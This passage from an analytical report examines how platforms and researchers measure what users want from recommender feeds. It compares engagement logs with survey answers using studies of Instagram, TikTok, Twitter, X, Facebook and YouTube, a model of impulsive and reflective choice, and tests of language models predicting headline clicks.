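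If the model scores the better video 2 and the worse one 1, the penalty is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the penalty is 1.31, so training pushes the scores towards the right order. Another penalty then moves the main ranking in the same direction.

A predicted answer is much weaker evidence than a real one. One platform in the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Both of Meta's models also take predicted engagement as an input. If likes and watch time contain little information about how people will answer, a model that depends heavily on them can't predict those answers well. An auditor should therefore ask for users' actual answers, because a platform's average "predicted satisfaction" may mostly measure engagement.

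Adding intention to return to the ranking had small effects in a 14-day experiment.

| Measure | Change, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

Bakhshi and colleagues label these changes as percentages in one place and as percentage points in another. They probably mean percentages, because sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. If so, someone who opened the app ten times a day would open it one extra time in about eleven months. Negative feedback changed more, falling to about 986 reports for every 1,000 there would otherwise have been.

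Other companies' results were similarly small. In a seven-day test in two parts of Kuaishou's app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other. After TikTok launched its model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate at which surveyed users called videos inappropriate by 2.06%. The companies made only modest adjustments to rankings that still relied mainly on engagement, so these small effects don't show that users were already content with their feeds.

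### In-feed answers as audit evidence

A random in-feed survey can estimate the share of views that users didn't want, which neither BEEF nor a count of rule-breaking content provides. TikTok's second survey comes close. It asks whether a video is suitable for the platform, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" can choose a reason. The result is a share of views, like view prevalence, except that users decide which views count. The reasons range from "hateful" and "violent" to "uninteresting", so an auditor would need the figures for each one. Reviewers could also check the videos against TikTok's rules. This would answer Béjar's question about how much upsetting content breaks the rules, at least for videos in the feed.

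Companies choose the survey questions, and they often judge a question by whether it predicts use. Yu and colleagues support TikTok's satisfaction survey by noting that its results correlate strongly with the number of daily users. Several platforms in the workshop had tried different wordings until they found one that matched their existing measures of quality. This can be ordinary checking, since a new measure should agree with existing ones that are good. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could use the same method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. If a company keeps only the questions whose answers rise with use, that choice partly explains any later finding that satisfied users come back more often.

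A platform may also limit how far it acts on survey answers if doing so reduces use. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a Facebook survey that asked whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Facebook trained a model to demote such posts, and in early tests people saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed but didn't reduce use, and Facebook approved it. A company spokesman told the reporters that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, but according to an internal summary, the team tried another approach because use had dropped.

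High survey ratings don't show that a video is harmless. An in-feed survey reaches only people who were recommended the video because they seemed likely to enjoy it. Fortune (2019) reported that loyal viewers of controversial YouTube stars typically give very positive survey answers. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and it uses human evaluators' judgements to demote such videos regardless of their ratings.

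Bakhshi and colleagues accept that ratings of single items can't be added up into a rating of a whole evening. In YouTube's account of its system, an executive admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. He might have given each video four stars and still regretted watching so many. Some platforms therefore also ask about whole sessions. One YouTube survey asked people what they had experienced on their homepage that day, with options such as too many "clickbait" videos or too few new topics. Such questions again rely somewhat on memory, but only of the past few hours.

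Outsiders can't rerun any of these surveys, and companies tend to publish changes instead of levels. Meta announced that high ratings had risen by 5.4% without stating the share they rose from. Readers have to calculate the share of matching videos, about 39%, from the precision, recall and accuracy, and Meta doesn't specify which ratings on the five-point scale counted as a match. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, last updated in March 2025, lists the chance that a user will share, like, hide or keep watching a video, along with other actions, but no predicted survey answer. The list covers only some of the predictions and is older than the announcement, so the two don't conflict, but a reader of that page couldn't tell whether survey answers affected the ranking.

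Researchers can survey users themselves through browser extensions. *Social-Annotate* (2026) presents an extension that inserts a researcher's questions into the pages of 12 platforms. Piccardi (2024) explains how an extension can also reorder or remove posts in a volunteer's feed before the page appears. An auditor could randomly assign volunteers to different rankings and ask everyone the same question, without the platform choosing the wording. But the extension can only reorder or remove posts that the platform has already sent to the browser, so it can't test what a different recommender would have picked from everything available.

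## Whether clicks or answers show what people want

When Facebook tested a ranking that demoted posts users considered "bad for the world", people opened Facebook less often. The new feed was worse if behaviour shows what people want, but better if their survey answers do. In the second case, the old feed had been drawing people in with posts they would rather have missed. We can't tell from the test which reading is right, because actions and answers are each evidence of what people want only under certain conditions.

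### From an action to a want

Treating a logged action as a revealed preference assumes four things:

1. The user had a real choice.
2. The user knew what they were choosing.
3. The user did not act on mere impulse.
4. The log recorded the action that matters.

Platforms make some choices for their users by setting defaults. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied about 5,000 active American users of X. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Some of the 76% may have preferred the algorithm, and others may never have thought about it. A defender of revealed preference can reply that the chronological feed was in the next tab and that a quarter of users had found it. This reply is fair here because people see the tab whenever they open the app, but it would be weak for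 a setting hidden in a menu.

Other people's choices also limit a user's own. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues used real payments to measure how much college students valued TikTok and Instagram. Students wanted an average of $59 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, and $47 to deactivate Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

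A log would show these students using TikTok, and in a survey they would probably say they wanted to keep their accounts. Neither would show that many of them would prefer a world in which nobody had an account. The students' choices were still informative, since they did prefer being on TikTok to being left out of it. But a company can't cite such choices as proof that its users are glad the product exists. An auditor also can't judge TikTok's recommender by the students' preference for a world without accounts, because they could want the whole platform gone for reasons unrelated to how it ranks videos.

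People also click before they know what they will get. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, analysed tests in which the website Upworthy showed readers randomly chosen headlines for the same article. In one pair, readers clicked on a headline that named Batman 0.27% of the time, and on one that called him only "this superhero" 1.20% of the time. Both led to the same article, so the fourfold difference can't mean that one group of readers wanted the article more. The vaguer headline may have made people more curious.

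A platform can reply that later behaviour corrects such mistakes. Disappointed readers close the page, and someone who has opened an app every day for a year has a good idea of what it offers. Repeated use is therefore better evidence of what people want than a single click. But a recommender keeps changing what it shows, so experience is an imperfect guide to what a user will see next.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates impulse with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. The best objection is that people can act quickly without acting against their wishes. They laugh at jokes without deliberating, and a person who plans an evening of lectures but watches comedy may have planned badly. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that impulsive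 appeal can be harmless, but they choose to treat what a person wants on reflection as what they really want. This is a value judgement that neither logs nor surveys can test.

A log doesn't record attention, and some of the likes it does record are attempts to steer the recommender, as participants told Cen and colleagues. Platforms can reduce the resulting errors by combining many signals, including hides and reports. But only a few percent of users press those buttons, so the combined data still consists mostly of clicks and watch time.

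### A model of impulsive and reflective choice

Kleinberg and colleagues turn the chip example into a model. They treat a user as two decision-makers who share one phone. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and, if it likes the item, moves straight on to the next. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, but during a session it can leave only when the impulsive self isn't hooked. The model has four quantities:

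- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **p** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for an average of p ÷ (1 − p) further items. These give the reflective self nothing and cost it W each. Adding the phases together gives:

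items per session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare per session = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − p × W ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and the platform makes its content more moreish without changing anything else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

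As p rises from 0 to 0.8, time spent rises by 40% and welfare falls by 80%. Once p passes five sixths, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the reflective self stops opening the app. A platform that tracked only session length would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user suddenly left.

A platform could also lengthen sessions by holding the reflective self's interest. With p at 0 and q at about 0.93, the average session would again be 14 items, but welfare would be 7 instead of 1. Session length alone therefore can't show whether a change helped people or kept them on the platform longer than they wanted.

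Moreishness isn't always harmful either. Suppose the items that hook people are also better, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Welfare then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to 4.2 at p = 0.8, so the platform would be right to make its content harder to put down, up to a point.

Time can be a poor measure of value even when users never act on impulse (p = 0). Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. Short videos with v = 3 and q = 0.5 produce sessions of two items and a welfare of 4. A drawn-out series with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 produces a welfare of only 2 but sessions of ten items, so a recommender that maximised time would choose the series.

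Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to use surveys to tell which situation a platform is in. One is to ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare their answers with the log. In the example with p = 0.8, users want 10 items and consume 14. The platform shouldn't simply minimise this gap, though, because people who have quit in disgust also spend no unwanted time there.

Another suggestion, to ask people how satisfied they are after each session and check whether longer sessions are better, can mislead. With p = 0.8, the model implies an average welfare of about 4 for sessions of 30 items and slightly below zero for sessions of 10. Very long sessions do well because most of them happen when the reflective self stays interested. An auditor who compared sessions could conclude that longer is better, even though the more moreish content had cut average welfare from 5 to 1. Surveying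 random groups of users who get different versions of the feed would avoid this mistake.

The model proves that time spent and user welfare can move in opposite directions, but not that they often do. It assumes that people can judge in advance what a visit is worth, and that each item is an independent draw from the same pool. It also assumes that the platform wants its users to be better off, which strengthens the argument because even a well-meaning company would make the mistake if it took time spent as a measure of what users want.

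### From an answer to a want

Treating an answer as evidence of a want has its own assumptions:

1. The user understood the question.
2. The user can judge what they want.
3. The user answered candidly.
4. The answer takes account of the costs.

A question as simple as "Do you want to see more posts like this?" can confuse people, because "like this" could refer to the topic, the author or the tone. Someone who says no to an angry post about housing might welcome a calm one. Researchers can identify such problems by interviewing people before a survey begins. Misunderstandings partly cancel out when researchers compare the answers of people randomly assigned to different feeds.

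Some people may not have settled preferences to report. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), one participant thought many users "don't have a strong preference", and another suggested that someone might feel liberal one day and not the next. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments also showed that people can be wrong about why they chose something. But a person can know that she is tired of diet videos without knowing why she watches them. If a survey asks about an item she has just seen, she only has to react to it, which is much easier than describing an ideal feed.

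People are less likely to answer candidly about respectable content. They may say they want fact-checks and science news because they think they should. One reply is that an ideal is still informative, since someone who wishes she read more science has a reason to welcome a feed that helps her do it, even if she would enjoy gossip more tonight. An auditor needs to decide whether to measure people's ideals or what they would enjoy now, and word the question accordingly, for example by asking about "your ideal feed" or "the next ten minutes".

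Most survey questions also let people ask for things without giving anything up. A respondent can ask for more local news, fewer adverts and more posts from friends, but a feed has to rank one item above another. Researchers can force a trade-off by giving people a limited budget or using real money, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. The kind of budget matters, because dividing points between posts makes people compare them but doesn't make them spend any time reading the ones they choose.

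### Young adults' news choices

Kim and colleagues used such a budget in their study of American social media users aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among these posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal news feed. Half the posts in each set came from sources the researchers classed as low quality, such as conspiracy pages and highly partisan sites.

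The 20 people in the final sample gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. This fits the idea that people click on things they don't value. But the study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately excluded four people who didn't have it.

The researchers' definition of a gap was also easy to meet. Participants had a gap if they interacted with a low-quality post but gave its category no more than one coin. Someone who spread the ten coins as evenly as possible across the eight posts would give six of them one coin each. If that person clicked on a low-quality post from one of those six categories, the researchers would record a gap, even though the person was almost indifferent. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this definition, but that doesn't mean nine in ten young adults dislike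 what they click on.

In follow-up interviews, participants arranged up to 15 posts into a feed for an imaginary person, such as a young activist or a young conservative. The researchers hoped that designing for someone else would reduce the pressure to look good. They compared each feed with a ranking of the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top.

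Most participants preferred their own feeds and described the engagement ranking as divisive. But four of the 20 produced feeds close to that ranking. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a company that wanted to keep people on its site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't act on that preference because they didn't know which sources were reliable.

The engagement in the interview comparison came from Facebook users in general, while the feeds contained what 20 participants thought would suit somebody else. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether people contradict themselves. It is better evidence of what young adults think a news feed should be like than of what they want for themselves.

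### Twitter's ranking and its users' ratings

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger audit, which asked 806 American Twitter users about posts from their own feeds. In February 2023, participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants, who had not seen the ranked feed during collection, then rated all of these tweets in random order.

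The comparison partly separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people choose to follow. The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
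| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm chose. But the political tweets it chose were angrier than those in the chronological feed, and people wanted them less. This gap was modest. If ratings followed a bell curve, people would still rate a political tweet from the algorithm above one from the chronological feed about 45% of the time.

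Milli and colleagues compare the survey answers of 806 participants with the behaviour of different people. They didn't measure what the participants clicked on. As evidence of revealed preference, they cite Twitter's internal experiments, in which the engagement ranking made users spend more time on the platform. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated about twenty tweets one after another, which is a more deliberate way to read than scrolling.

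The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was less angry and less partisan, and made people happier. People were bound to want its tweets more, since the researchers chose them on that basis, but the lower anger is a real finding because they hadn't used anger to choose the tweets.

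The new feed may also have reinforced people's existing views. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility than Twitter's feed towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. A recommender that followed these answers could remove the attacks a person dislikes and keep the ones they enjoy. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

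One explanation is that people prefer to hear from their own political side even on reflection. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues, in which ranking by engagement favored people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced this bias. People may endorse their political loyalty when they think about it, while other group biases may be more automatic.

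Another explanation is that the available tweets from the other side were unusually unpleasant. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of them. With a larger pool, people might have picked polite tweets from the other side. In a further test, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side, so using people's answers doesn't inevitably cause reinforcement.

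Participants in Kim and colleagues' interviews chose about as much political variety as the engagement ranking contained. That doesn't contradict the Twitter result, because they were choosing posts for somebody else, from a deliberately balanced set. People may think others should hear both sides but prefer not to themselves.

### Experiments that change the feed

An experiment can show how people respond to a different feed over several weeks, whereas an audit like the one on Twitter captures a single moment. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. They worked without X's help, recruiting participants from YouGov's survey panel and paying them to keep to their assigned feed. About 85% said they had mostly or always complied.

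Because people started on different feeds, the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off. The effects below are again in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Chronological to algorithmic | Algorithmic to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X, from survey answers | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
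| Low wellbeing | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The people in the first column used X more, which on the usual revealed-preference reasoning means they liked the algorithm, but they reported no improvement in wellbeing. The estimates make an average change of much more than a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely in either direction. This result is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which time spent can rise without any gain in welfare, but doesn't confirm it. People can enjoy a better feed without becoming noticeably more satisfied with life, and wellbeing questions are an insensitive measure of that enjoyment.

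The experiment also raises a problem for both kinds of evidence. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and kept following them. After the experiment, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. The recommender had influenced whom people followed, which is one of the most deliberate choices they make on a social network.

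The algorithm may have helped people find accounts they would always have liked, or it may have changed what they liked. Their views on policy also changed, which makes the second explanation plausible, but the experiment can't rule out the first. Either way, a chronological feed doesn't show what people wanted before the recommender affected them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their Twitter audit. Surveys have this problem too, because people who have spent years with an algorithm will answer with tastes it may have helped to form.

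This may also explain why turning an algorithm off often seems to do little. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users engaged less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation didn't detectably change. If people keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced, its influence can continue after it is turned off. However, most people who started on X's chronological feed had chosen it, so they may also have differed from the others in personality or other unmeasured ways.

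Another experiment hid posts instead of reordering them. Stalinski and colleagues, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the three platforms, consumed less content and saw fewer adverts. Their own posts also became less toxic, and they spent more time on platforms where the extension didn't hide anything.

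The time people spent could have dropped even if they didn't want toxic posts. In an accompanying survey experiment, toxic content increased engagement by making people curious, and someone can be curious about an argument in the comments and still regret reading it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, hiding toxic posts may have reduced p, in which case time would fall and welfare would rise. It may also have removed some posts that people valued, such as harsh but informative criticism, in which case welfare could fall too. To find out whether welfare rose or fell, researchers would need to ask the two groups how they felt about the time they spent.

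A single company's log is not enough, because Facebook's log would record the lost time but not that some of these users had moved to other platforms. They may have been looking for the toxic posts they were missing, or just for something to fill the time. In either case, platforms that compete for attention have a reason to keep such posts, which is why the researchers conclude that companies face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

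### One poll and several explanations

According to YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* (2026), 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, however, 38% prefer chronological feeds and 44% prefer algorithmic ones. These figures fit at least five explanations, so they don't establish that people who know the product best like it most.

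People who enjoy algorithmic feeds may spend more time on social media because most platforms offer such feeds. People who dislike the feeds use the platforms less or leave.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news report on the poll, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. If so, the feed has partly shaped their preference, which makes that preference weaker evidence that the feed suits them.

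Sky TG24 also reports that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age. If young people both use social media more and like algorithmic feeds more, the heaviest users would be more likely to prefer those feeds even if heavy use didn't change anyone's preference. Comparing heavy and light users of the same age would test whether age explains the difference.

**Many heavy users want to use social media less.** YouGov's *Most Britons have a negative view of social media companies* found that 46% of British social media users want to cut down, rising to 67% among those who spend three hours or more a day on it. A person can prefer the algorithm to a chronological feed and still want less of both. These figures are British, so they don't show that the heavy users in the American poll feel the same way.

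The reversal may be due to chance. The heaviest users are a small part of any general poll, and in a group of 200, sampling error could move a six-point lead by about 12 points in either direction. The difference between the heaviest users and everyone else is larger, so chance is less likely to explain all of it.

The format of the question also affects the size of the gap. An earlier survey, YouGov's *Social Media Preferences*, asked people to rate each kind of feed separately instead of choosing one. In that survey, 76% rated chronological order "good" and 48% rated algorithmic order "good". Since these add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have rated both good. Among them, the reported preference for chronological feeds may be slight, and a platform that offered both would satisfy them.

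People's settings on X differ from the preferences reported in the poll. Most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were using the algorithmic feed when it began, whereas most Americans with a preference in the poll chose chronological order. Participants who had chosen the chronological feed used X slightly more often than the rest, but in the poll, heavy users were more likely to prefer the algorithm. Frequent users of X may have been more likely to notice the other tab. They also used X more for news, which is easier to follow chronologically. The two patterns could both be real, since the poll covers social media in general.

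To separate some of these explanations, researchers could randomly assign people to an algorithmic or chronological feed for several weeks, then ask which they prefer and let them keep their feed or switch. If people assigned to the algorithmic feed were more likely to prefer it than people assigned to the chronological one, use would be shaping the preference. If many people said they preferred the other feed but didn't switch, even though switching took a single tap, inertia or impulse would be a better explanation.

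### Language models in place of respondents

Surveys are slow, and some researchers and companies now ask language models to predict how an audience will respond. Jung and An tested whether such predictions match what people do. They used 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines in which one had a clearly higher click rate than the other. They gave some models only a question about the headlines, and first trained others on click records from earlier tests.

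| Model | Picked the headline with more clicks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which got the higher click rate | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, trained on clicks | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 87.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A small model trained on clicks beat every model that Jung and An prompted without training, including much larger ones. The prompted models also consistently misjudged headlines with question marks. These headlines tended to get fewer clicks than others for the same article, but the untrained Qwen model favored them. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly disfavored them, but the effect was less than half as large as in the click data.

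Training on behaviour didn't help on every task. When prompted with a reader's history, Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted news clicks about as well as the trained model (38.6% against 38.1%, where guessing would give about 22%). Neither model did much better than guessing at predicting how long people watched a video. But when both could use still images from the videos, the trained model predicted likes on 200 new short videos correctly 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the prompted model.

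Jung and An describe the prompted answers as reflecting stated preferences, but they surveyed no people and say that they didn't test people's own stated preferences. Their results show that a model's answers can differ from readers' clicks, but not that readers' own answers would have differed in the same way or that readers would have made the same mistake about question marks. Before using a model in place of respondents, an auditor would need to compare its answers with real people's answers to the same questions.

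The models trained on clicks cannot replace survey respondents either. One of them correctly predicted that a headline with "this superhero" would get more clicks than one that named Batman. A publisher could use that prediction to choose a headline, but would still have to ask readers whether they were glad they had opened the article.

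## Linking survey answers to logs for the same people

Linked studies collect clicks and survey answers from the same people. If a publisher collects them from separate groups of readers, it can't tell whether the people who clicked were the ones who regretted clicking. Researchers link the two kinds of data in four main ways.

| Design | Consent | Matching | What the records contain | Main cost |
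|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform attaches answers to its own log | Person answers the survey; terms of service usually cover the log | Account ID | Activity on every device where the person logs in | Little money, but only the company can do it |
| Data donation | Person requests a file and uploads it | Code from the survey | Past activity, in whatever form the platform exports it | Payments to donors, and heavy dropout |
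| Browser extension or tracking panel | Person installs software | Panel ID or code | Pages displayed or sites visited after installation | Building and updating software that mostly misses phone apps |
| Research platform | Person agrees on joining | Subscriber ID | What the researchers' own recommender selected, and the clicks | Running a service that people want to keep using |

The first design, which Instagram used for the BEEF survey, has the most complete records. But users may not realise that the company will attach their answers to their viewing history, and outsiders can't repeat the study.

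In the other designs, researchers have to ask participants for their records. Consent is clearer, but fewer people take part, and a mistyped code or a shared computer can link one person's answers to another's feed. Linking also makes the data more sensitive. An answer about self-harm reveals much more when it is linked to six months of viewing history, and a feed can include posts by friends who never agreed to join a study.

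### Instagram's feeds and teenagers' body image

During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually classified a sample of what those teenagers had seen on the app over three months. Reuters published a redacted copy of the internal report in October 2025, and Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the Reuters account of the findings.

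The researchers looked for what they called "eating disorder adjacent content". This included posts that prominently displayed the chest, buttocks or thighs, posts that judged body types, and posts about disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram didn't ban such material, but parents, teenagers and outside experts had told Meta they thought it could be harmful.

| Share of what the teenagers saw | 223 who often felt bad about their bodies | The other 926 |
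|---|---|---|
| Eating disorder adjacent content | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| "Mature themes", "Risky behavior", "Harm & Cruelty" and "Suffering" combined | 27% | 13.6% |

A teenager who saw 1,000 posts a week would have seen about 105 of the first kind if she was in the most affected group, and about 33 otherwise.

A survey alone could have shown that 19% of these teenagers often felt bad about their bodies. It could also have included a question about how many posts about bodies they saw, but teenagers who are unhappy with their bodies may notice and remember such posts more than others do. They might then have reported seeing more of these posts even if their feeds were no different.

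Logs alone would have shown that eating disorder adjacent content made up about 4.7% of what the average teenager in the study saw. They might also have shown that some feeds contained far more of it than others, but not that those feeds tended to belong to the teenagers who felt worst. Assuming everyone saw the same number of posts, the most affected fifth received about 43% of this content.

People also had to label the logged content. Meta found that its existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content it thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. This didn't surprise the researchers, because the company had built the tools to catch rule-breaking posts and had only recently begun work on one for this material. If the tools missed the same share in both groups, they would have flagged about 0.4% of the most affected group's views instead of 27%, and 0.2% of the others' instead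 of 13.6%.

Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings". The posts may have made teenagers feel worse. Alternatively, teenagers who already felt bad may have looked for such posts or lingered on them, and the recommender may then have supplied more. Both could also happen, with each making the other worse.

A third factor could produce the same pattern. Suppose body-focused posts make up 8% of girls' feeds and 2% of boys', regardless of how they feel. If girls are 90% of the most affected group and 40% of the others, such posts will average 7.4% of feeds in the first group and 4.4% in the second, even though they have no connection with feelings among girls or among boys. Comparing teenagers of the same age and sex would remove this difference, but not differences caused by unmeasured factors, such as an interest in dance or bodybuilding.

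Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its method robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content, since much of what people see comes from the feed and not from searching. Her reading is reasonable, and it is a concern if a recommender responds to a distressed teenager's curiosity about harmful content by showing more of it, even if the distress came first. But the published percentages don't separate recommended posts from those the teenagers found by searching or saw from accounts they had chosen to follow, which Meta could do with its logs.

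Meta could test whether the posts make teenagers feel worse by showing fewer of them to a randomly chosen group and later asking everyone the same question about their bodies. This experiment would be easier to justify than most because it would only remove content that Meta's own advisers wanted it to limit.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and improving its products. He pointed to Meta's plan to show minors content in line with PG-13 film ratings, and said that since July 2025 the company had halved the age-restricted content teenage users saw. Body-focused posts may not have fallen by half, because many of them may not have been age-restricted. Repeating the 2023–24 study would show whether the gap between the two groups had narrowed.

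### TikTok histories and an addiction scale

Outsiders can run a smaller version of this design through data donation. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, asked whether TikTok records could identify people who felt addicted to the app. Clinicians define addiction by the harm a compulsion causes, not by the amount of use, so a log alone can't establish that someone is addicted.

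The researchers surveyed 1,590 regular TikTok users on Prolific with six questions adapted from a scale for Facebook addiction, such as whether they had tried and failed to cut down and whether their use caused conflict in their lives. Answers ranged from 1 to 5. The researchers classed people as "highly likely addicted" if they scored at least 3 on four or more questions, or if they agreed that they were addicted to TikTok. This group included 436 people (27% of the sample), 78 of whom qualified only because they called themselves addicted. The threshold is low, since 3 is the middle of the scale, and the 27% is not a rate of clinical addiction.

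The researchers then invited everyone to request their TikTok data under the right of access in European data protection law and donate it. They paid $5 for the viewing history and $1 for each further type of data, up to $16. The donation site removed private messages and IP addresses before it accepted a file.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Answered the survey | 1,590 |
| Signed up to donate | 430 |
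| Came back to the donation site | 187 |
| Had at least 90 days of history in the right format | 107 |

Only about 7% of respondents ended up with linked data. The 107 donors, who had together watched 4.2 million videos, were paid no more than about $1,700 in total. People classed as highly likely to be addicted were 27% of those surveyed but 36% of donors, so an estimate of their share based on donors alone would have been too high.

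TikTok's file gave only a link to each video and the time viewing began, so the researchers estimated watch time from the gap before the next video. They treated gaps of more than about three minutes as likely breaks. They could retrieve details for 88% of the different videos. The rest had disappeared from TikTok or belonged to accounts that had since become private. These missing videos would be a serious gap in an audit of harmful content, since they may include videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules.

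The highly likely addicted group watched for an average of 87 minutes a day, compared with 50 minutes for the least addicted group. They came back every four to five hours, while the least addicted group came back about every nine hours, but their sessions weren't significantly longer. The groups didn't differ detectably in how often they watched a video to the end, or in the share of videos with cheerful descriptions.

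When Yang and colleagues trained a model to pick out the highly likely addicted donors from their use, it found about 18 of the 39 and wrongly flagged 9 other people. They summarise this with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The model scored 0.55. Flagging all 107 donors would have scored 0.53, with perfect recall and 36% precision. The model was more useful than that comparison suggests, since two thirds of the people it flagged felt addicted, but it missed more than half of those who did. A platform would therefore need to survey its users, as well as log these measures of use, to find most of the people who feel addicted.

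### Browser extensions on YouTube

A browser extension can record the recommendations on a page, which TikTok's exported file doesn't show, as well as the videos a person opens. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used one to record the YouTube activity of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and linked it to their survey answers about race and gender.

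Viewing of extremist channels was heavily concentrated among a small group of people who had expressed high levels of racial and gender resentment beforehand. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other websites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw or followed recommendations for such videos.

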